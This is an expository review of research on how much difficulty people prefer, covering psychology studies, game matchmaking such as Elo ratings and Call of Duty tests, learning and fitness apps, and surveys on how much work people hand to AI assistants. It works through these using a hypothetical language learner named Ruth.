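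Their general beliefs about difficulty were much less informative. About nine days earlier, on average, the students had rated how strongly they agreed that a task that feels difficult is probably impossible for them. For each extra point of agreement on the six-point scale, they later included 0.35 fewer hard puzzles, but the ratings accounted for only about 5% of the differences between students in this number. Believing that a difficult task is probably important did not predict their choices.

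Kiper, Oyserman and Yan (2024), in *I'll take the high road*, asked 537 students about easier and harder ways to reach the same goal, such as strengthening their stomach muscles with electrical pulses or with floor exercises. Students who saw difficulty as a sign that something is impossible said they were more likely to use the low-effort methods. Those who believed that hardship builds character said they were more likely to use the high-effort methods and less likely to use the low-effort ones. Students who scored one point higher on either belief rated their likelihood of using a method only about 0.1 to 0.2 points higher or lower on a six-point scale.

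These answers may not be about effort alone. The low-effort ways to build muscle or lose weight included surgery, and students on average rated the low-effort methods for those goals as harder to use than the high-effort ones. For good grades, the low-effort methods included finding assignments online and getting answers, which some students may have rejected as dishonest. If Ruth said "I don't want to take the easy way," an assistant would still have to find out what she disliked about the easy way.

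Beliefs about difficulty also vary from day to day. Burbidge and Oyserman had 260 students keep diaries for two weeks. Differences between students accounted for 59% of the variation in how much they saw difficulty as a sign of importance, and 46% of the variation in how much they saw it as a sign of impossibility. The rest came from changes within the same student and from measurement error. If Ruth is similar, a questionnaire she fills in one day will only roughly describe her beliefs on other days.

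Testing someone's limits might also change them. In another experiment, Burbidge and Oyserman gave 551 students one of three sets of word puzzles. Students whose set included eight puzzles with no solution afterwards agreed more that difficulty means impossibility, and less that it means importance. The other two groups showed no clear change, though the groups did not differ significantly overall. Still, an assistant that gave Ruth unsolvable exercises to find out how much difficulty she could handle might leave her less willing to try hard ones.

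### Reading difficulty from people's posts

An assistant could also try to learn from what people write unprompted. In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, Deng and Li (2026) measured how much people wrote about difficulty on Keep, a Chinese fitness app. Their data covered 177,829 users and about 2.7 million weeks of posts and exercise records.

The method uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. It has four steps:

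1. Average the embeddings of words for the hard end of the scale, such as "limit" and "overcome", and separately those for the easy end, such as "basic" and "beginner".
2. Subtract the easy average from the hard one, and divide the result by its length. This gives a direction that runs from easy to hard.
3. Average the embeddings of all the words the person posted that week.
4. Multiply this average by the direction, number by number, and add up the results. A higher total means that the person's words lie further towards the hard end.

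Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of 200, with a hard average of (5, 4) and an easy average of (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A week of posts averaging (1, 2) would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0.

When a person's difficulty score was one standard deviation higher, they exercised about 5% less the following week, an average difference of less than a minute. Goal-setting theory seems to predict the opposite, since challenging goals usually improve performance. Deng and Li explain that people who write about difficulty on the app are often tired or frustrated, so the score measures the difficulty they express rather than how challenging their goals are.

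It would be an even worse measure of preferred difficulty. The hard end of the scale includes both "breakthrough" and "grit one's teeth", so a proud user and a miserable one could get the same score. The method averages words without regard to their order, so "hard but worth it" and "worth it but hard" get the same score. Deng and Li found that their scores agreed closely with human judgements of two other qualities, how specific people's goals were and how they felt physically, but they did not make this comparison for difficulty. At most, a rising score might be a reason to ask Ruth whether her exercises had become too hard.

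### When people misjudge what they will enjoy

Ratings are the most direct evidence of satisfaction. Researchers can collect them through experience sampling, which involves signaling people at random moments and asking what they are doing and how they feel. In 1989, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre published a study of 78 working adults who carried pagers for a week. They counted a moment as flow when a person rated both the challenge and their own skill as high. In what became known as the paradox of work, most of these moments happened at work, yet people were more motivated during leisure, whatever the quality of the experience.

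If people feel less like doing the activities that absorb them most, an assistant that follows their wishes will give them too little challenge. But there are other explanations for this pattern. Work is usually more demanding than leisure, so flow will be more common at work if its definition requires high challenge. People may also want to stop working because they are tired or because somebody else sets their tasks, not because they misjudge the experience. Being absorbed in an activity also doesn't mean that a person will be glad about it later.

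Forecasting errors are easier to identify when people predict how much they will enjoy something and then do it. In 2011, Matthew Ruby, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues reported that people underestimated how much they would enjoy exercising because they focused on the unpleasant beginning. People might make the same mistake about a hard conversation if the first two minutes are the worst, though a workout is hard more because it takes effort than because they might fail.

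Suppose Ruth expects to rate an easy exercise 6 out of 10 and a hard one 5, but would rate them 6 and 7 after doing them. If she chooses by her forecasts, with b = 1, she will pick the easy exercise 73% of the time, and she will probably ask for it too. Her words and choices would then agree but both be wrong, so their agreement is not enough to show what would satisfy her.

An assistant could detect this by asking her for a forecast before some exercises and a rating afterwards. If her forecasts for hard exercises were regularly 2 points too low, it could tell her so or add 2 points to her future forecasts. As with her brother's runs, the comparison would be fair only if some of the hard exercises fell on evenings picked at random.

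### Building an estimate from few ratings

A model of preferred difficulty has to predict how satisfied a particular person will be after tasks of different difficulty. The studies above of choices, statements and posts do not predict satisfaction. Ogulmus and colleagues measured choices, Burbidge and Oyserman predicted choices and daily attitudes, Kiper and colleagues studied what students said they would do, and Deng and Li predicted minutes of exercise.

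A simple version could use the formula

satisfaction = a + k × d − c × d²

where d is the person's chance of failing. If k and c are positive, satisfaction peaks at d = k/(2c), provided that this is a possible chance of failing. With a = 5, k = 6 and c = 10, Ruth would be most satisfied with exercises that she fails 30% of the time, which she would rate 5.9 on average. The assistant would need a separate estimate of her skill to know which exercises those were.

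Estimating the curve from one person's ratings takes a long time. Suppose Ruth's ratings for exercises of the same difficulty vary with a standard deviation of 2 points because of her mood, the topic and other factors. To detect a difference of 1 point between two difficulties, the assistant would need a standard error of about 0.5. Since 2 × √(2/32) = 0.5, that takes 32 evenings at each difficulty, or 64 in all, and her tastes may change in that time.

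Other people's ratings can improve the estimate. Suppose the preferred chance of failing varies among users around an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Ruth's first few ratings suggest 60%, with a standard error of 15 points. Her own data and the group's average then get equal weight, so the best estimate is 50%. After four times as many ratings, her standard error falls to 7.5 points and her own data get 80% of the weight. If they still suggest 60%, the estimate rises to 56%. Her choices and statements could improve the early estimates in the same way, but only if researchers first measured how well they predict later satisfaction.

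### How to test an estimate

The test is whether the model can predict ratings that were not used to build it. Researchers could run it with several hundred language learners over three months:

1. Estimate each learner's skill, and prepare exercises that the learner would fail about 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, keeping their length and topics similar.
2. Each evening, ask which difficulty the learner would like, and on some evenings how satisfied they expect to be with it.
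3. Give them the difficulty they asked for on half the evenings, chosen at random, and a random difficulty on the rest.
4. Ask how satisfied they are the same night, and again a week later.
5. Fit the model to the first two months of data, and use it to predict each learner's ratings in the third month on the evenings with a random difficulty.

As with digital twins, a low average error would not be enough, because a model could achieve it without any information about the difficulty each person prefers. The researchers should compare the full model with a simpler one that includes each learner's average rating but treats the effect of difficulty as the same for everyone. If the full model is no better at predicting which difficulties a given learner will rate higher, it has not learned that person's preferred difficulty. They could then remove the choices, statements and early ratings from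 the full model one at a time to see which were useful.

If the model failed, the researchers could look for the reason by estimating each learner's curve separately from odd and even weeks. If the two estimates were similar but did not predict the third month, people's preferences had probably changed. If the estimates were unrelated, there may have been too few ratings, or the differences between people may have been too small to matter.

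Assigning difficulty at random could distort what the researchers want to measure, because people may enjoy a challenge they picked and resent the same one when an app imposes it. The researchers can estimate this effect using the evenings when learners got the difficulty they requested. If learners rate a 50% chance of failing at 7 when they asked for it and 5 when it came at random, having a choice may add up to 2 points. Some of that gap would arise because learners ask for hard exercises on good days. The researchers would therefore also need evenings when a learner asked for a hard exercise and the random draw assigned one, without the learner knowing that the draw had ignored the request.

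## Games, lessons and coaching programs that set difficulty

Video games, arithmetic lessons and fitness apps already adjust difficulty to individual users, so part of the assistant's problem with Ruth has been solved. Most set difficulty to give users a fixed chance of success or to keep them using the program. Few ask people afterwards whether they were glad they did the task.

### Estimating skill and choosing a task

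These programs usually repeat four steps:

1. Estimate the person's skill.
2. Predict their chance of success at each available task.
3. Choose a task where that chance is close to a target.
4. See how the person does, and update the estimate.

A common way to do this is with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed to rank chess players. In a learning program, each task has a rating too, as if it were an opponent. The predicted chance of success is

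P = 1 / (1 + 10^((task's rating − learner's rating) / 400))

This is the logit model again, with skill and difficulty in place of the utilities of two options. A learner rated 1500 has a 1/(1 + 10^0.25) = 36% chance of succeeding at a task rated 1600. For the same learner to have a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1, the task must be rated 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191, points below the learner, which is about 1309.

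After each task, the program changes the learner's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and K sets how fast ratings change. With K = 32, a learner who solves the task rated 1600 gains about 20 points, and one who fails it loses about 12. The task's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the program also updates its estimate of the task's difficulty. On a task with a 75% chance of success, succeeding adds 8 points and failing subtracts 24, so someone who succeeds three times out of four keeps the same rating on average.

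With a high K, a rating follows real improvement quickly but also drops too far after bad luck or a bad night. If Ruth is exhausted and fails four exercises in a row, each of which the program gave her a 75% chance of passing, her rating falls by 96 points. Once she is rested, she will have an 84% chance of passing the next exercise that the program rates at 75%.

The loop can find an exercise that gives Ruth a 75% or a 50% chance of success, but it can't determine which would satisfy her more. Theories of the best difficulty differ on this. Designers therefore pick a target by judgement, or adjust difficulty to maximise something they can count.

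### Predicting difficulty for individual players

An Elo rating represents skill as a single number, but two players with the same rating may struggle with different levels of a game. *Personalized Game Difficulty Prediction Using Factorization Machines* (Kristensen, Burelli and colleagues, 2022) instead applies a method from recommendation systems to Lily's Garden, a mobile puzzle game with more than 6,000 levels. It measures difficulty by how many attempts a player needed to pass a level.

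A factorization machine adds together a number for the level, a number for the player, and a term for how the two interact. In its simplest form,

attempts = level's number + player's number + (level's factor × player's factor)

Suppose a level's number is 4 and its factor is 2, and two players both have a number of 0. The model predicts 3 attempts for the player whose factor is −0.5 and 5 for the player whose factor is 0.5. On a tutorial level with a factor of 0, it predicts the same number of attempts for both. In the trained model, the main factor was close to zero for tutorials and largest for hard levels where strategy mattered. Players with a negative factor tended to need fewer attempts than others.

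The researchers had data on 759,382 players and set aside 1% of them to test the model on levels after the 150th. Predicting the average number of attempts for everyone was off by about 2.5 attempts per level. The factorization machine beat this only after it had data on 10 to 30 levels a player had completed, or about 10 if the data included details such as how many moves the player used. Its predictions were less accurate for levels further ahead. Luck affects every attempt, so no method could have predicted perfectly.

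The researchers did not measure enjoyment. They also included only people who had reached level 200, so the model was not trained on data from players who quit earlier, some of whom may have found the game too hard. Players of Lily's Garden who run out of moves can buy five more, so the most profitable difficulty may not be the one players like best, even though the designers make sure everyone can pass every level without paying.

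Other systems use such predictions to keep people playing. In 2017 Su Xue and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts described one that estimated a player's chances of winning, failing and quitting. As Kristensen and colleagues explain, it based these estimates on the player's progress and number of attempts. It then set the difficulty to keep people in the game for as long as possible. Xue and colleagues reported that engagement rose by up to 9%.

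A game that people play for longer is not necessarily better. Suppose players on the last level of a game quit after 10% of their failures. If they win an easy version 90% of the time, they play 1.10 rounds on average and 99% of them finish. If they win a hard version half the time, they play 1.82 rounds on average and 91% finish. A system that maximises rounds will choose the hard version, although more people give up. Some players may well prefer the hard version, but the number of rounds is not evidence that they do.

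### Call of Duty's matchmaking test

In online games, difficulty often depends on the other players. Activision, which publishes the Call of Duty series of shooting games, has argued with players for years about how it chooses their opponents.

Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes how the company's system matches players. After each match, the system compares everyone's performance and updates their skill ratings, with larger changes when the result was unlikely, much as in Elo. When forming a new match, it prioritizes fast connections and short waits, but it also tries to group players of similar skill and balance the teams. In a match between 12 average players, replacing one of them with someone at the 80th percentile of skill gives that player's team more than a 70% chance of winning.

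Some players try to get easier opponents by playing badly on purpose, which is called "reverse boosting". Activision therefore avoids measures of skill that players could lower by killing their own characters. Reverse boosting is unusually strong evidence that someone wants an easier game, since they give up matches to get it. It also makes the skill estimate wrong for the people who most want the difficulty changed.

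Critics want skill to count for less in matchmaking. According to PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years, Black Ops 7 will finally ditch* (2025), their main argument is that grouping players of similar skill makes matches less varied. Players suffer fewer crushing defeats but also get fewer easy victories, so every match becomes a hard struggle.

In early 2024, Activision tested looser skill-based matching in the game Modern Warfare III. It gave skill less weight when matching half of the players in North America and left the system unchanged for the other half. After a month, it divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two halves.

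| Outcome with looser matching | Most players | Most skilled tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the game within 14 days | Fell in the other nine groups | Rose |
| Quitting during a match | Rose for 80% of players | Fell |
| Kills per minute | Fell for the bottom 20–30%, little change for the next 60% | Rose |
| One-sided matches in Team Deathmatch | Rose | Rose |

Activision acknowledges that the fall in returning players may look small, but argues that it would compound. If the weakest players leave, the next weakest become the weakest and start losing more, so they leave too, until only the very best remain. A month-long test could not confirm this prediction.

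Other tests gave similar results. When Activision protected only the bottom quarter of players and loosened matching for everyone else, the number of players fell within two weeks. When it tightened matching, 90% of players quit less often, but highly skilled players had a worse experience. Activision did not adopt the tighter system, and said it wanted a balance.

Random assignment makes the 2024 test much better evidence than a comparison of two different games. The test's results by skill level are less certain, because Activision grouped people by their average skill during the test, which the change in matching could have affected. Activision also warns that friends who play together can blur the difference between groups in some kinds of test.

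### Looser matching becomes the default

Activision nevertheless made looser matching the default the following year, in the game Black Ops 7. During its public beta in October 2025, the studio Treyarch offered a list of matches with "minimal skill consideration". Many players liked it, and Treyarch announced that the full game would work the same way. The announcement came a day before the release of a rival game, Battlefield 6, and PC Gamer thought the timing was probably not a coincidence. PC Gamer's staff had tried the looser matches and generally hadn't noticed much difference.

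Some players doubted that Treyarch had kept its promise. In *Chatter over Call of Duty*, McCrae describes a YouTuber who played ten games on his experienced account and ten on a new one. His connection delay was in the 20-millisecond range in one game on the experienced account and in eight on the new one. He took this to mean that the system still sometimes put skill ahead of connection speed. Twenty games are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the time of day.

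In July 2026, Activision partly reversed the change. GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better* reports that the company introduced a new system for three categories of match in Black Ops 7, including the quick matches. Activision said the system was inspired by older games in the series, and it kept looser "Open" matching as an option. Bauer's *Black Ops 7 bringt Matchmaking wie früher zurück* reports that Xclusive Ace, the YouTuber who had run the connection test, tried the new system that August. He played among very strong players in a match that left little room for mistakes, and he found it more tiring than an Open one.

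Activision, however, said that quitting had fallen in every skill group since July, and by 41% for more than half of players, according to GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet* (August 2026). The company also said that Open matching had led to over 32% more quitting and over 14% fewer kills. It gave a figure of "over 50%" for "Not Fun" ratings, but it isn't clear whether more than half of the ratings were "Not Fun" or such ratings had risen by more than half. Players disputed other claims, including one that waiting times had fallen.

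These figures are weaker evidence than the 2024 test if they only compare the periods before and after July. The update changed more than how much skill counted, and players who disliked it could move to Open matches or leave the game. Quitting in the new system could fall because the people most likely to quit were no longer using it.

Activision offered both systems in the beta of its next game, Modern Warfare 4. Bauer reports in *Modern Warfare 4-Entwickler hört ausgerechnet beim größten Streitpunkt plötzlich auf zu reden* that Infinity Ward left matchmaking off its September list of what it was still working on, and that one of the studio's heads said he had nothing new to share about it. The game launched in October 2026 without Open matching. VICE's *Call of Duty Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Launches Without Open Matchmaking* notes that Activision had promised Open matching only for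 Black Ops 7 and the beta. At the time of VICE's report, Activision had not explained the omission or said whether Open matching would return.

### Whether players enjoy what keeps them playing

The players who asked for looser matching may not be the ones who played less when they got it, so the large apparent conflict between players' words and choices may not be real. PC Gamer notes that the loudest critics of skill-based matching tend to be highly skilled players and streamers, who would gain most from weaker opponents. In the 2024 test, the most skilled tenth did return more often and quit less with looser matching, while the players who left may never have asked for it. Activision grouped players by skill, not by opinion, so its results can't show whether anyone who asked for looser matching then enjoyed it less.

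Players can also sincerely ask for something that would make them worse off as a group. Someone who asks for easier matches may be imagining only the ones they would win, but one team's chance of winning goes up only if the other's goes down. Suppose every player would rate a match 8 out of 10 with a 70% chance of winning, 7 with a 50% chance, and 4 with a 30% chance. Each would be most satisfied as the favourite, but uneven matches would give them an average of (8 + 4)/2 = 6, compared with 7 for even ones.

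Even a perfect estimate of each player's preferred difficulty would therefore not settle how to match them, because someone would still have to decide whose preferences to put first. Activision's figures show that in a Call of Duty game with loose matching, the weakest tenth of players finished in the bottom half of a Team Deathmatch nearly 90% of the time. In a game with tighter matching, this fell to about 75%, and other players had to fill those places. Letting people choose between the two systems would not fully solve the problem either. According to the official Call of Duty website in 2024, weaker players would probably avoid matches that ignored skill, which would leave the strong players with only each other.

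Ruth's exercises do not have this problem, since nobody loses when she conjugates a verb correctly.

Activision accepts that fun can't be measured directly. It relies on how long people play, how often they quit and how matches end, partly because players in its surveys report less fun when quitting is more common and matches are one-sided. Quitting is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but less quitting doesn't prove that a system is more fun, because people may stay to the end of a close match that they find exhausting. Returning to the game is weaker evidence of fun, since people also return out of habit or because their friends are playing.

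Activision makes more money when more people play, so it has a good reason to find out what keeps players and probably measures it carefully. But it also has a reason to describe whatever keeps them as fun, and it chooses which results to publish. It could strengthen its case by asking randomly chosen players in both halves of a test whether they were glad they had played that evening, and reporting the answers for each skill group. If the bottom nine tenths of players by skill were also less satisfied with looser matching, Activision would have much better grounds for ignoring the complaints.

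### Practising arithmetic

Educational programs use the same loop, but their goal is learning. Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic, rates children and problems with a version of Elo that scores both speed and accuracy. Children can choose from three difficulty levels, set so that they should solve about 90%, 75% or 60% of the problems. By the ordinary Elo formula, a child rated 1500 would get problems rated near 1118, 1309 or 1430.

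In 2013 Brenda Jansen and colleagues compared these three targets by assigning 207 children to one of the success rates or to a control group for six weeks. Children with higher success rates improved more at maths, apparently because they attempted more problems. Anxiety about maths fell by similar amounts in every group.

If easier problems help mainly by getting children to do more of them, the result may not apply when the amount of practice is fixed. Ruth practices for ten minutes a night, so easy exercises would teach her more only if she did enough extra ones in that time or practiced on more nights. However, the reading study mentioned earlier found no difference in engagement between two success rates.

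Jansen and colleagues also asked the children how good they felt they were at maths. Their answers are a closer measure of satisfaction than test scores are, but a child can feel competent and still be bored. More practice doesn't show that children preferred the easier problems either, because a child can do more easy problems in the same time.

Math Garden's choice of three levels could help estimate how much difficulty someone prefers. Each level sets a success rate for the particular child, not for people in general. If Ruth could choose a 90%, 75% or 60% chance of success each evening, her choices would show how much difficulty she wanted at that moment, but not whether it would satisfy her.

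### Step goals and health goals

Learners usually give a lesson their attention, but a health goal competes with everything else in their day. Many fitness apps set the same target for everyone, such as 10,000 steps, which is trivial for a postman and discouraging for someone who usually walks 3,000.

Adaptive step goals use the person's own recent record. In 2013 Marc Adams and colleagues reported a trial of goals set at the 60th percentile of a person's last nine days, which is roughly the fourth-highest of the nine. Suppose Ruth's brother walked these numbers of steps, in thousands, from lowest to highest:

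3, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 7, 8, 10

His goal for tomorrow would be 6,000. If his habits don't change, tomorrow's total is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when compared with the previous nine days, so he has about a 4 in 10 chance of reaching the goal. The goal rises if he walks more and falls after a bad week.

The method therefore has a target success rate, even though nobody has to estimate the person's skill. For a person who does not improve, this rate is much lower than any of Math Garden's. In the trial, people with adaptive goals increased their steps more than people with a fixed goal of 10,000, but the trial had only 20 participants. The method aims to get people to walk more, which it could do even if they felt like failures six days out of ten.

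Another approach is to set goals that people feel confident they can reach. Psychologists call this confidence self-efficacy. Mohan (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Common Model of Cognition*, tested an app called PARCoach with 60 people for four weeks. They chose to work on walking, eating more fruit and vegetables, or eating mindfully. The app then randomly offered each person either three easy behaviours or three hard ones, classified by how difficult people in an earlier survey had found them. Participants picked one of the three, said how confident they were of doing it, and reported each day whether they had.

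The random difference in difficulty had no statistically significant effect on how often people completed their behaviour, but their confidence did predict it. With each step up the five-point confidence scale, the odds of completing the behaviour on a given day were about 1.6 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 62%. Mohan concludes that a coaching app should recommend behaviours each person believes they can do, so that they succeed repeatedly.

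The results only partly support this. The app measured confidence after people had chosen a goal, and never used it to select one. Confident people may also have had more free time or practice, in which case they would have succeeded with other goals too. The random comparison is also inconclusive. Completion was somewhat lower in the hard group, but a study of 60 people could easily have missed a real effect, and people who saw three hard behaviours could still pick the one that suited them best.

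Reminders, which Mohan also assigned at random, had a much larger effect. People assigned 14 reminders over the four weeks had about eleven times the odds of reporting a completed behaviour as people assigned none. Some of this difference may reflect better reporting, because the analysis counted days without a report as days when the person did not complete the behaviour. Even so, if people were mostly forgetting, it would be a mistake for a program to make goals easier after every missed day. It would reduce an exercise that Ruth could already do when she only needed a message at a better time.

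PARCoach also asked people "Was doing it worth the effort?", which is close to asking how satisfied they were. Their answers rose slightly with each earlier success and fell somewhat more with each failure. People's ratings of a behaviour's difficulty predicted whether they would complete it over the following days, but their ratings of its worth did not. A coach that chose goals only by how likely people were to complete them could therefore miss the ones they found most worthwhile. This is tentative, because ratings of difficulty, confidence, enthusiasm and worth probably overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. Mohan used the worth rating to predict completion, not to find the difficulty that people valued most.

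### An assistant that suggests which goal to pursue

Health apps adjust goals that people have already chosen. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead built an assistant that suggested which goal to work on first. Users named the most important thing they wanted to achieve in life, which the assistant valued at 100%. They then added other goals, valued them relative to the first, broke each goal into milestones, and estimated how many hours everything would take. The assistant calculated points for each milestone and recommended the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour.

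The researchers randomly assigned 259 people to get the assistant's suggestion, a goal picked at random from their own list, or no suggestion. People in the last group rated the most important goal they had chosen for themselves.

| | Assistant's suggestion | Random suggestion | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction with the suggestions, from −3 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.57 | Not applicable |
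| Median motivation to pursue the goal, out of 10 | 6.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Median hours planned for the next week | 2 | Not given | 8 |

People were no more satisfied with the assistant's suggestions than with random ones. They also rated the goals it suggested as less useful and less interesting than random goals, and were less inclined to use the assistant again than people who received random suggestions.

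The likely cause was the formula. Suppose Ruth values speaking fluent Spanish at 100 points and thinks it will take another 600 hours, while returning a library book is worth 1 point and takes half an hour. Spanish earns about 0.17 points an hour and the library book earns 2, so the book scores 12 times as high. Lieder and colleagues found that the assistant tended to recommend small goals that people could finish quickly. They suggest that people underestimated how much more valuable their most important goals were, and that a scale from 1% to 100% made this worse. On that scale, Ruth could not report that Spanish matters 10,000 times as much to her as the library book.

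People may also favour goals they chose themselves, which would explain some of the difference in motivation. This preference can't explain why they preferred random suggestions to the assistant's, since both came from the same kind of list. The difference in planned hours is harder to interpret, because a small goal needs less time anyway.

Unlike most of the systems above, this one included a direct question about satisfaction, but people answered it a few minutes after seeing the suggestion, before starting the work. Ruth might be unimpressed by a suggestion to phone the electricity company but very pleased the next day that she had called. To detect such a change, the researchers would have had to ask again after people had finished or given up on the goal.

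## How much work people want to leave to AI assistants

Once a person has chosen a goal, an assistant can still make it easier by doing part of the work. Suppose Ruth's letter to her landlord has four paragraphs. On her own, she has a 95% chance of getting each of the first three right, and a 50% chance with the last, which needs the subjunctive. If her mistakes are unrelated, her chance of getting the whole letter right is 0.95³ × 0.5 = 43%. This rises to 45% if the assistant writes one of the easy paragraphs, and to 86% if it writes the hard one. The assistant writes a quarter of the letter in both cases, so the share of the work that people hand over, which is what most research measures, is only a rough guide to how difficult they want the rest to be.

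### What people say they want to hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether losing it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but 4 or more for only about 7%. It was 2 or less for about 6%. These averages can hide disagreement between workers.

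When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, their most common reason was that automation would free up time for more valuable work (69%). They also said the task was repetitive (47%) or stressful (26%). Workers were somewhat less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28). In the arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation".

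These reasons suggest that people mainly want to hand over tasks that take a lot of effort, rather than tasks that are hard to get right. A repetitive task can take all afternoon even if hardly anyone fails at it. But the researchers did not ask how likely workers were to fail, and some of the stressful tasks may be stressful because workers are likely to fail at them.

Shao and colleagues also used a five-point scale of human involvement. At 1 the AI does the task alone, at 3 it is an equal partner, and at 5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly chose 5. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than a panel of AI experts did, and for 26.9% they chose the same amount.

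Shao and colleagues call these the levels that workers desire. However, they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a question about what AI can do. An accountant who expects an AI to make mistakes would say that a lot of collaboration is needed, even if she wanted to be rid of the task. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of workers expressed worries or other negative feelings, and 45% of those workers did not trust it to be accurate, capable or reliable. Answers to the question about automation are therefore better evidence of what people want.

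Anthropic (2026) launched a survey of its users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to how they used Claude. Asked what they wanted an economy shaped by AI to look like in ten years, over half hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, to have careers that still mattered, or to see new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Some people must have expressed both hopes, which are compatible. The sample was far from typical of workers in general, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women.

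### What people hand over in practice

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where a person hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the person works on it with Claude, checks something or learns. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in February 2026 and 52% in November 2025. These figures are similar to the "over half" who hope to collaborate, but they measure conversations rather than people's hopes for the next decade.

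Shao and colleagues compared their survey with earlier Claude usage and found that the ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of that usage. They conclude that usage may lag behind what workers need. But a small occupation would produce little usage no matter how eager its workers were, and the figure does not measure how much of a task people hand over when they use Claude.

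Blog posts and articles allow the closest comparison between products, because Anthropic says the underlying requests were similar. In the chat and Cowork versions of Claude, the median conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built mainly for programming, the median session that produced one had a single message from the user. Across all tasks, Anthropic rated the AI's freedom to make decisions 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task.

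Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model and still found some of the difference, so it concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people also choose the product, and someone who wants a whole article without further discussion may open Claude Code for that reason.

These articles do not show that arts and media workers were insincere about content creation. A plumber who needs a post about frozen pipes has little in common with a journalist, even if both ask for 600 words. Whoever the writers are, they can want to work on the same kind of task for 13 rounds or just finish it quickly, so an assistant could not tell how much to do from a record of the task alone.

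People's habits may change with experience too. In its report on February usage, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely to work on a task over several rounds and much less likely to hand it over entirely. They may have learned that working in rounds gets better results, or people who wanted to hand everything over may have been disappointed and left.

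### Whether students choose to work things out

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a mode that does less of a student's work. Anthropic's Learning mode guides students towards a solution with questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?" (Engadget, *Claude’s new Learning mode will prompt students to answer questions*). When students ask ChatGPT's study mode for the answer, it reminds them that they will learn more by working it out. But students can switch the mode off mid-conversation (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025).

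How often students leave these modes on would help show how much difficulty they choose, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure for study mode. It did test the mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams. TechDefused reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those without AI, while Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes no such gain in neuroscience. Because OpenAI assigned students to use the mode, the trial cannot show whether they would have chosen it.

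Many students may not choose to practice when an AI assistant offers other kinds of help. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant with general, homework and practice modes. Students used the practice mode least. The homework mode accounted for 54% of conversations, but this was not entirely the students' choice, because the assistant prompted them to switch to it when it detected homework questions.

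*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports more direct resistance. When an AI tutor offered students guidance, 49.0% ignored it, 20.8% reworded their questions to get around it, and 18.3% asked for the answer. The students also asked for more answers when assessments were near. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a student with an exam soon may care more about passing it than about working things out herself.

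These habits don't quite match what students say. *AI helps students with work, but more use doesn't mean better scores* (Singh, 2026) reports that in PISA 2025, an international study of 15-year-olds, students most often said they used AI "to help me learn". An education specialist at Anthropic told The Decoder that students they had interviewed worried about shortcuts and even "brain rot". But these were different students using different tools, and students can learn from a direct answer. If Ruth asks what "fianza" means, she may learn more from being told that it is a deposit than from five minutes of hints.

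Students respond to clear instructions. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who received guidance on using an AI with students who could use it however they liked. All of the guided students followed the rule of asking about the process rather than the answer, compared with 22% of the others. The guided students also wrote about 17 messages per session, compared with 11 for the others. But only 26% of the guided students followed a rule about active learning, compared with 11% of the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The instructions may have changed what students typed more than how much thinking they did.

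### How help changes the experience of work

More help does not always make people happier, so an assistant that does as much as people allow may do too much. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments, with 3,562 participants, on how help affects people's feelings about work. The tasks included writing emails and performance reviews. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without help.

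People did better work with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the task they did alone. When they switched to working alone, they felt more in control but more bored and less motivated by the work itself. Wu and colleagues think the AI's help made people feel disconnected from their work because they were not fully in charge of it. For this to explain the boredom and lower motivation, that feeling must have lasted into the second task, even though people felt more in control by then. A simpler possibility is that writing an email alone feels duller just after getting help with one.

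The drop in motivation means that an assistant that writes Ruth's letter on Monday could make Tuesday's exercise less appealing, so asking her on Monday night whether she liked the help would miss part of its effect. The drop does not show that people should have had less help with the first task, since they might have been glad to finish it sooner.

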